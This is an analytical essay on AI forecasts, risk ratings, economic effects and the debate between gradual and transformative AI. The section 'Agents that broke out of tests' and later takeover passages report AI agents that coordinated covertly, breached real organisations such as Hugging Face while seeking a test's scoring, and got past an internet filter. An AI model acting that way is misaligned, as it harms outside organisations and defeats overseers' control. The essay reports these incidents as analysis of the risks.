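The AI Digest survey based its questions about potential harms on OpenAI's safety ratings. Under a 2023 framework, the company rated its models low, medium, high or critical in four areas. Participants estimated the probability that each rating would rise by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI reports the results.

| Risk area | Increase | Median probability | Did it happen? |
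|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Acting autonomously | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category |

The Brier scores for the three settled questions are 0.16, 0.49 and 0.12. Their average, 0.26, is slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50 percent each time. If the questions had been independent, the three probabilities would have implied a 12 percent chance that all three ratings would rise. But the ratings tend to rise together, so the implied chance was higher.

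The largest error concerned weapons. A model could reach the high level by either helping an expert create a new kind of threat or giving someone with basic training meaningfully better help in creating a known one. Many participants argued that the first was unlikely, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. They also doubted the second, but Epoch AI says GPT-5.2 seems to have met that condition.

A higher rating does not show that anyone has been harmed, or even that novices can do more in a laboratory. The biology trial by Hong and colleagues, which used models from mid-2025, found no clear benefit for novices. OpenAI also has conflicting incentives when it sets a rating, because a high one brings scrutiny and costly safeguards but can also protect the company from blame and advertise its model's capabilities.

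The cybersecurity rating rose further in 2026. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as high in February, as a precaution, and on 1 September it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the critical level. The company had revised its framework in the meantime, so these levels may not exactly match those in the survey.

#### Agents that broke out of tests

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents' main aim seemed to be to learn how the test was scored. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. In September, another OpenAI agent got past an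 internet filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI then said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

These incidents are more direct evidence of danger than the ratings, because they involved real systems that the agents had no permission to enter. But they happened during companies' own tests and training, so they do not show how often agents behave this way in ordinary use.

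### Public concern

AI Digest also asked participants to forecast what percentage of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem at the end of 2025. The median forecast was 2 percent, up from about 0.4 percent in late 2024. The result was about 0.6 percent, a much smaller rise than forecast.

Such small percentages are imprecise, since 0.6 percent is only six people in a poll of 1,000. The question also measures only what people worry about most, so it misses anyone who is very uneasy about AI but even more worried about the cost of living.

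Epoch AI suspects that many participants chose a round number. The few who forecast more than 5 percent often expected job losses and safety fears to push AI up the list of public problems. The job losses did not come, so these participants were wrong about public concern partly because they were wrong about employment. The participants were also unusually worried about AI. Three-quarters gave more than a 10 percent chance that human-level machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, and they may have expected others to come to agree with them.

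AI became a more prominent political issue in 2026. CNA's *Fed's Warsh to take stock of AI revolution* reports a backlash against data centres around the November midterm elections, with the mayor of Oakland, California, joining a movement to ban their construction locally. People's objections ranged from land use to children's mental health. A small group can organise this kind of opposition, so it does not show whether 2 percent of Americans would now name technology as the most important problem.

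### Why the errors ran in different directions

The outcomes that forecasters underestimated depend closely on what models can do. OpenAI can raise a risk rating as soon as its tests show a new ability, without waiting for customers or the public to respond. Revenue depends on customers, but it can rise quickly if a few thousand firms that already use AI heavily spend more.

AI raises national output only when many firms reorganise their work, and each stage that AI does not speed up limits the gain, as it does in software. The poll figure for public concern depends on how people rank AI against other issues. Even if every American became somewhat more worried about AI, the figure would not change unless some began to rank it above everything else.

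AI revenue is also small relative to the economy. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue of about $131 billion is less than 0.5% of US GDP, which is more than $30 trillion a year, and some of that revenue comes from abroad. AI revenue could therefore be double the forecast while GDP stayed almost exactly on trend, so the same view of AI could lead forecasters to get revenue wrong and GDP right.

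Epoch AI adds that participants had poorer data on real-world effects than on benchmarks. For a benchmark, they could often extend a series of past scores. For public concern, they had little more than a figure close to zero, so they could defend almost any small number.

Some of the pattern could also be chance. The AI Digest survey had only one question about revenue, one about public concern and three settled questions about risk. On two of the three risk questions, the median forecast was above 50 percent and the event happened. Other evidence strengthens the case for a real difference between effects. LEAP's superforecasters also underestimated revenue, and forecasters expected much more uplift than the programmers' trial found.

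## How to weigh ordinary continuation against transformation

AI had changed national output and employment little by late 2026, as leading supporters of both ordinary continuation and the transformative scenario had expected. The two sides disagree mainly about what happens once AI can do most AI research. Supporters of the transformative scenario expect progress to speed up enormously then, while supporters of ordinary continuation expect obstacles outside the laboratory to keep the effects gradual.

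### The case for ordinary continuation

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from AI research to social change into four stages. Developers build a more capable model, firms turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and finally organisations and laws change so that people can make full use of them. Each stage has its own speed limit. AI as Normal Technology gives the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology even though failing to modernise is very expensive.

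Suppose the four stages take 1, 2, 3 and 10 years, one after another, for a total of 16. If AI shortens the first stage to a month, the total falls only to about 15 years. If it also halves the second and third stages, the total is still more than 12 years. Real stages overlap, but the total time still depends most on the slowest one.

Narayanan and Kapoor think even self-improving AI would face obstacles that better technical design cannot remove. For example, a hospital still has to allow a more capable medical model to use its records.

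The record so far fits their view. As Hanania pointed out in November 2026, predictions that AI would improve very quickly have come true, but predictions that it would transform the world have not. Kokotajlo's record shows the same split. Narayanan and Kapoor call the technical predictions in his 2021 essay about AI in 2026 eerily accurate, but say its social predictions mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which Kokotajlo has conceded. Accurate predictions about capability are therefore weak evidence that a forecaster can predict social change.

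Adoption also looks ordinary so far. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, Vinsel (2026) told a meeting of historians that people were taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable". But the people he describes are using AI that still needs human direction for most work, so their behaviour is weak evidence about how AI that didn't need direction would spread.

Narayanan argued in a July 2026 lecture, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), that his framework is correct unless a discontinuity occurs, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He added that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

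### The case for transformation

An AI company can use a new model for its own research as soon as the model is ready, without persuading customers or regulators. The obstacles that slow adoption elsewhere are therefore weakest in AI research. If better AI speeds up that research, the next improvement comes sooner and speeds up the research again.

Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, described this loop in a conversation with Kokotajlo that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Computing power and real-world data stay roughly fixed, but each generation of AI uses them more efficiently. In the extreme case, the world gets perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to make this likely.

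The outcome depends on whether each improvement takes more or less time than the last. Suppose the first doubling of AI software's efficiency takes 6 months and each later doubling takes k times as long as the one before. Ten doublings, about a thousandfold improvement, then take

6 × (1 − k¹⁰) / (1 − k) months

If k is 0.8, ten doublings take about 27 months, and the tenth takes less than one month. If k is 1.2, they take about 156 months, or 13 years. More capable AI researchers lower k, while k rises if the remaining ideas are harder to find or if researchers have to wait for experiments on a limited number of chips. Nobody has measured k well enough to rule out either case.

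Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said in a lecture that AI produced more mathematical advances in October 2026 than were made in the previous decade. He asked what would happen if the same happened in machine learning (BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026)). He accepts that machine learning is messier and depends more on computing power, but companies are also investing far more in automating it.

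The comparison is most convincing for research whose results can be scored quickly and clearly, such as making a training program run faster. It is less convincing for choosing which questions to study, a task the agents did badly in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues.

#### Danger without diffusion

Christiano also fears that a company could lose control of very capable systems during development and that they could then overpower a government. This would not have to wait for firms to adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI's risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a counterexample, because OpenAI's agents attacked a real company during a test.

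Christiano and Wiblin (2026) argue in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that the break-in followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. It differed mainly in that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and did not seek full control, which are large differences. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI without first giving it the right goals, and that doing so is not particularly hard. One leading company failed to do so in this incident, which is evidence that control is hard, but not that it is impossible.

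### The latest forecasts

METR's November report on Anthropic led several forecasters to move their dates earlier. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. Lifland and colleagues define that milestone as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
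| Lifland, Kokotajlo and co-authors | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | More likely than not |
| Lifland, Kokotajlo and co-authors | AI that can do all white-collar work, before 2028 | 35–65% |
| Christiano | Superintelligence within a year | About 33% |
| Zvi | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Somewhat under 50% |
| Kokotajlo | Self-accelerating AI progress within about three years | Over 50% |
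| Erdil | Self-accelerating AI progress within about three years | 10–20% |
| Erdil | Full automation of work | Median 2040 |

The forecasts by Lifland's group and Christiano assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. They also concern different events. AI that can do AI research better than people might still be bad at running a hospital, for example, so averaging the forecasts would be meaningless.

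In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano said the risk of an AI takeover in the next year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. He said it would be significantly higher if companies moved at full speed without precautions. Even among people who worry about such risks, most still think the most extreme dangers are a few years away, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

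Forecast dates have also moved a long way in both directions. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. An important reason was that the group had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before fully automating it. After METR's estimate, less than a year later, this correction looked too large. Zvi thinks the new dates move in the right direction but that some people are overreacting.

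Dwarkesh Patel, who earlier contrasted impressive models with useful ones, now predicts that AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030 (The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*). Narayanan and Kapoor give no comparable date, but they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. Erdil's median of 2040 is later than Kokotajlo expects and earlier than Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

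#### LEAP's three scenarios

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel about slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. The experts' average answers were 28 percent for slow and 23 percent for rapid, which leaves 49 percent for moderate. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but does not transform society.

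The experts estimated what share of the panel would eventually choose each scenario as the best match for events, so these percentages are not probabilities of the scenarios. An expert who sees a 23 percent chance that the whole panel will choose "rapid", and otherwise expects no one to, should answer 23 percent. An expert who is certain that 23 percent of the panel will choose "rapid" should give the same answer, despite having a very different view of the future. The question also had no separate option for anyone who expected less progress than the slow scenario describes.

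The institute can fairly reply that it relies on the panel's later judgment because no agreed measurement separates rapid from moderate progress. It can also say that asking for the "best match" lets people count a near standstill as slow progress. These choices make the question usable, but a share of votes is still not the probability of an event. The scenarios also mostly describe what AI can do, so an expert could expect rapid progress and still think that hospitals and schools will change slowly.

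### Where the two camps agreed

In July 2025 Kapoor and Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, spent two days at a workshop looking for firm disagreements about the near future and found none. In November 2025 the two camps published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

Much of it concerns "strong AGI", which they define as AI that can learn, adapt, work on its own and cooperate at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything people can, but faster and more cheaply. Both camps expected AI to be a normal technology until strong AGI arrived. They thought industries would hand over tasks gradually, and people whose tasks AI took over could usually switch to others.

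This is the reply to Hanania's point that large effects have not appeared. Kokotajlo and his co-authors had signed the statement a year earlier, so they did not invent the reply after the effects failed to appear. But the reply also means that the small effects so far do not support the transformative scenario.

The statement contains several predictions with dates.

| Shared prediction | Status in late 2026 |
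|---|---|
| AI may match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | Already true of some |
| AI may still fail at simple tasks, such as booking a flight online, at the end of 2029 | Not yet due |
| Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029 | Not yet due; Kokotajlo now disagrees |
| People will still do most work in early 2029 | Not yet due; true so far |
| AI will not be able to discover new science independently in early 2029 | In doubt |

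The first two are only about what is possible, so almost no result could prove them wrong. The first still looks well judged because it included ARC-AGI-3, on which GPT-6 Astra, with its best harness, scored 99.9 percent ten months later.

The prediction about science is the most likely to fail, because of the mathematical results of autumn 2026. Someone could defend it by saying that mathematics isn't a science, or that the agents did not work independently because OpenAI's staff chose the Navier–Stokes problem and passed ideas from one agent to another. Those defences would have sounded weaker before the proof. The prediction has more than two years to run, and a small improvement in AI would be enough to prove it wrong.

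The agreement about strong AGI no longer holds. In the statement, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2035 and 2033, and said they barely agreed that it would probably not come before 2029. A year later, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Their group's estimates of the chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028, which is close to the same thing, range from 35 to 65 percent.

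The camps disagree more clearly about how strong AGI could develop than about the economy of 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade. They don't expect this, because they think developers can build such a system only through repeated experience in the real world, which limits the pace. Christiano told Patel that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could become too capable for people to control.

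### How to update on new evidence

A finding supports one view over another only if it is likelier under that view. The size of the update depends on how much likelier:

odds after = odds before × P(finding if transformation is coming) / P(finding if it is not)

Suppose a reader starts with odds of 1 to 4 that AI will transform the economy by 2035, which is a probability of 20 percent. She then learns three things. An outside team finds that AI has sped up research at one company, which she considers twice as likely if transformation is coming. A group of forecasters publishes a model that predicts fully automated research within a year, and she again doubles the odds. Another company then finds little speed-up, which halves them. Her odds are now

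1/4 × 2 × 2 × 1/2 = 1/2

That is 1 to 2, or 33 percent.

Then she notices that the forecasters built their prediction on the outside team's estimate. If they added nothing of their own, she has counted one finding twice, and the odds should be 1/4 × 2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Her probability is then still 20 percent.

The real evidence of November 2026 has a similar structure. Lifland and colleagues say the METR report was the biggest influence on their new forecast, and Christiano spoke in the weeks after the report came out. A reader who updates separately on METR, Lifland and Christiano is probably counting much of the same evidence three times. Lifland's and Christiano's reasoning can still be useful, because a good forecaster may see implications that the reader missed.

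On 18 November OpenAI published research on how AI was affecting its own progress. Mother Jones reports that, on a measure similar to METR's main one, the research found only a small increase in how fast OpenAI's models were improving. Staff still found AI valuable, and many used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of it a day. This research is the closest real counterpart to the invented third finding. The data OpenAI published were more detailed than what Anthropic allowed METR to release.

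#### Surprising findings

A finding that nobody expected can still favour one side. Even the most aggressive forecast by Lifland's group had given less than a 4 percent chance to the acceleration that METR's estimate implies. If supporters of ordinary continuation would have given it 1 percent, the finding multiplies the odds of transformation by up to four. If they would have given it the same chance as Lifland's group, the odds don't change. Narayanan and Kapoor published no such number, so readers have to guess it, and the size of the update depends on their guess.

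A very surprising estimate is also more likely to be wrong. METR said it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3, which would be much less remarkable.

#### Why test scores say little about diffusion

Both camps expected AI to do very well on benchmarks, so high scores are weak evidence for transformation. Suppose a reader thinks there was a 90 percent chance of scores as high as those of 2026 if transformation is coming and an 80 percent chance if it is not. If the reader started with a 20 percent probability of transformation, the scores raise the odds from 0.25 to 0.28 and the probability to only 22 percent.

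Disappointing scores would have been more informative. On the same figures, they had a 10 percent chance if transformation is coming and a 20 percent chance if it is not, so they would have halved the odds of transformation and lowered its probability to 11 percent. The transformative scenario required high scores, but these were also likely without it, so they are only weak evidence for it.

Scores are more informative about narrower disputes. The mathematical results are strong evidence against the view that language models could not find new proofs. They provide almost no evidence about how quickly a hospital changes its procedures, because that depends on its staff, insurers and regulators.

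The small economic effects seen in 2026 were also likely under both views, so they should lower the odds of transformation only slightly. Effects this small at the end of 2029 would lower the odds much more, because the transformative scenario predicts larger effects by then.

### The argument from past technologies

Electricity, computers and the internet all spread gradually, and Narayanan and Kapoor count all powerful technologies like these as normal. We can get a useful starting probability from this history with Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of something that has never happened. If 20 earlier general-purpose technologies all took decades to change the economy, the rule gives the next one a chance of 1 / (20 + 2), or about 5 percent, of doing it faster.

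That figure depends on AI being similar to the other 20 in the ways that affect its speed. The main reason to doubt this is that AI might do the work of adoption itself. Firms were slow to adopt computers partly because they needed technical staff, security experts and special software. According to Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, human-level AI could meet all of those needs, starting the day after a firm signed a contract, and could also plan the firm's employee training. The essay also gives regulation as a very strong reason to expect a longer delay.

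People still do much of this work today. AI as Normal Technology describes how OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as John Deere, the farm-machinery maker, to help them use its models. Developers would probably not pay for this if their models could already do the work. This does not settle what more capable models will do, but readers can watch whether the practice continues.

The historical argument is therefore strong evidence that hospitals, courts and most firms will change slowly while AI remains a tool. It is much weaker evidence about the speed of research inside an AI company, where a few thousand people who already like the technology make the decisions. It is also weak evidence about attacks by AI agents, because an attack doesn't depend on customers adopting AI.

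### The argument from trend lines

Supporters of transformation usually extend trends instead. Christiano said that AI progress has to slow eventually, but that nothing suggests it will in the next four years and that another ten years of progress are reasonably likely. Simple extrapolation has a good record on AI capability. In the 2022 tournament and the AI Digest survey, forecasters were often wrong because they ignored a trend.

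But the trend depends partly on AI companies' spending and computing power, which have grown enormously over the past few years. Mother Jones points out that this growth may not continue. Suppose extra computing power accounts for half of the 15 points that the Epoch Capabilities Index gains each year. If companies stopped adding computing power, the index would gain only 7.5 points a year unless AI's help with research made up the difference.

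Lifland and colleagues estimated the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher by several routes.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Straight-line trend in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI handles | Late 2027 |
| Trend in how much each ECI point speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
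| Exponential trend in staff's own estimates of AI's help | Mid-2028 |

The five forecasts' dates look close together, but their methods overlap, so they aren't independent. Most rely on METR's estimate, data from Anthropic or people's own reports of how much AI helps them, and METR's study of programmers showed how wrong such reports can be. All five also extrapolate from measures of progress in AI research, not of finished work in other fields. Naam found that the tasks AI reliably completes inside companies are much shorter than benchmark trends imply.

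Small differences in acceleration also grow quickly. If AI research now runs at 2 times its old speed and the multiple doubles every year, the next three years would bring about 20 years of progress at the old speed. If it runs at 1.3 times and the multiple grows by 30 percent a year, they would bring about 6 years. METR considers both starting values plausible, so the report is compatible with either a transformation by 2030 or three unusually good years.

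Trend lines predict next year's scores better than they predict the date of automated research. Extending a trend assumes that its causes stay the same, while the transformative scenario depends on AI becoming a new cause of its own improvement. Progress could then be faster or slower than the trend.

### Observations that would separate the views

Some notable successes and failures would not help decide between the two camps. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, yet his median for full automation is still 2040. Success at these tasks would therefore not favour Kokotajlo over him. If AI could not book flights reliably in 2029, that would not separate the camps either, because both said it would not surprise them much.

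The following results would be more useful. The thresholds are rough but far enough apart that ordinary measurement error should not move a result from one column to the other.

| Measure | Late 2026 | Favours transformation | Favours continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of real research tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time at OpenAI | About 16 minutes | Over 4 hours by the end of 2027 | Under 1 hour by the end of 2027 |
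| How much AI speeds up AI progress, as judged by outsiders | About 1.7 times at Anthropic | At least 3 times at two companies by the end of 2027 | Under 1.5 times at most companies |
| US labour productivity | Up 2.1 percent in a year | Over 4 percent a year for two years by 2030 | Under 2.5 percent a year until 2030 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | About $131 billion | Over $500 billion by the end of 2027 | Under $250 billion by the end of 2027 |

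Growth from 16 minutes to 4 hours is almost four doublings, or about one every three and a half months. Staying under an hour would mean fewer than two doublings, or less than one every seven months. This is probably the best early test, because it uses real work and we don't have to wait for the rest of the economy to see the result.

Productivity data are the best test of whether AI has changed the economy, but they arrive late. By the time economists had two years of reliable data, a fast transformation might be well under way. Revenue data arrive sooner but are harder to interpret, because a chip shortage can reduce revenue and a few heavy users can raise it.

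Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections. A fair test would be two tournaments of several hundred questions each. If AI working alone clearly beat the best human teams in both, that would count against their claim that few mental tasks leave much room to improve on human performance, but it would not show that diffusion had become faster. Narayanan and Kapoor are also turning HAL, their project for testing AI agents, into an early warning system for abilities that could have large real-world effects.

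It is best to decide how much a result should change an estimate before the result arrives. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that transformation is coming. She gives OpenAI's models a 40 percent chance of passing the 4-hour threshold if it is and a 10 percent chance if it is not. If the models pass, her estimate rises to 50 percent, because that result is four times as likely if transformation is coming. If they fall short, it drops to 14 percent, because that result is two-thirds as likely if transformation is coming.

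The same method can be used to compare forecasts at the end of 2027. Suppose one forecaster gives a 60 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher by then and another gives 10 percent. If none exists by then, the second forecaster will have given that outcome a 90 percent chance and the first 40 percent, so the result favours the second by a little more than two to one. That would be real evidence against the first forecast, but it would not refute it. Zvi would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to such a system existed by the end of 2028.

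These tests don't work if people deliberately slow AI down, because most of the early forecasts assume nobody will. OpenAI paused some of its training in September 2026, and if the whole industry paused for longer, a missed date would be almost no evidence against a forecast. Forecasters could prevent later arguments by saying now how long a pause would have to last, and at how many companies, before their forecasts no longer applied.

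### Planning for a wide range of dates

The philosopher Toby Ord argued earlier in 2026 that most people should adopt a broad probability distribution over early and late dates instead of choosing between them, and should plan for the whole range. Well-informed experts have disagreed for years, so anyone confident in a narrow range has to assume that many equally careful people are wrong.

Ord's own median was 2038 for AI that doubles the pace of science and technology and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals. His 80 percent interval ran from 3 to 100 years. Even Kokotajlo, whom people associate with 2027, had a wide range when Ord wrote. His most likely year for AI that matches top experts at nearly every mental task was 2028, but he gave only a 27 percent chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80 percent interval extended beyond 2050.

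Ord warns against two mistakes. The first is using uncertainty as an excuse to pick whichever plausible date is most convenient. For example, a government that sees a 20 percent chance of transformation within five years cannot plan only for the other 80 percent. The second is waiting until the experts agree, because they may not agree until the transformation has begun, when only crude responses are left.

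He also defends slow projects, such as writing a book, founding an organisation or training researchers. He put the chance of transformation within five years at about 1 in 5. If a book takes five years to have an effect and would be worthless after a transformation, that risk reduces its expected value to 80 percent of what it would otherwise be. For someone who puts the chance at 60 percent, the figure is only 40 percent. Without the risk, the book would then have to be 2.5 times as valuable as the best project with an immediate effect to be equally worth doing.

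Other people who work on AI risk object that early dates deserve more attention than their probability alone would justify. A sudden transformation would be more dangerous because fewer people would be ready, and it is easier to plan for a world like today's than for the world of 2040. Work that assumes an early date is also often useful if the transformation comes late. Ord agrees that governments and academics should do more to prepare for early dates, but he suspects that specialists in AI risk already focus on them too heavily. A large group can divide its effort, so the objection is a better reason for some members to focus on early dates than for all of them to do so.

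People should still update a broad distribution when new evidence arrives. Ord wrote before METR's report, and a reader who accepts the report might reasonably give more weight to the next few years, but would still need a plan for 2040. Zvi is much more worried about 2027 than Ord was, but he also rejects plans that assume the crucial events will come after 2027 and plans that have no fallback if they do.

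The case for some policies depends little on how quickly AI changes society. Narayanan and Kapoor expected decades of gradual change and Kokotajlo and Lifland expected something far faster, but in a joint statement they all supported independent audits of AI developers, stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They also agreed that nobody should give today's AI control of critical systems.
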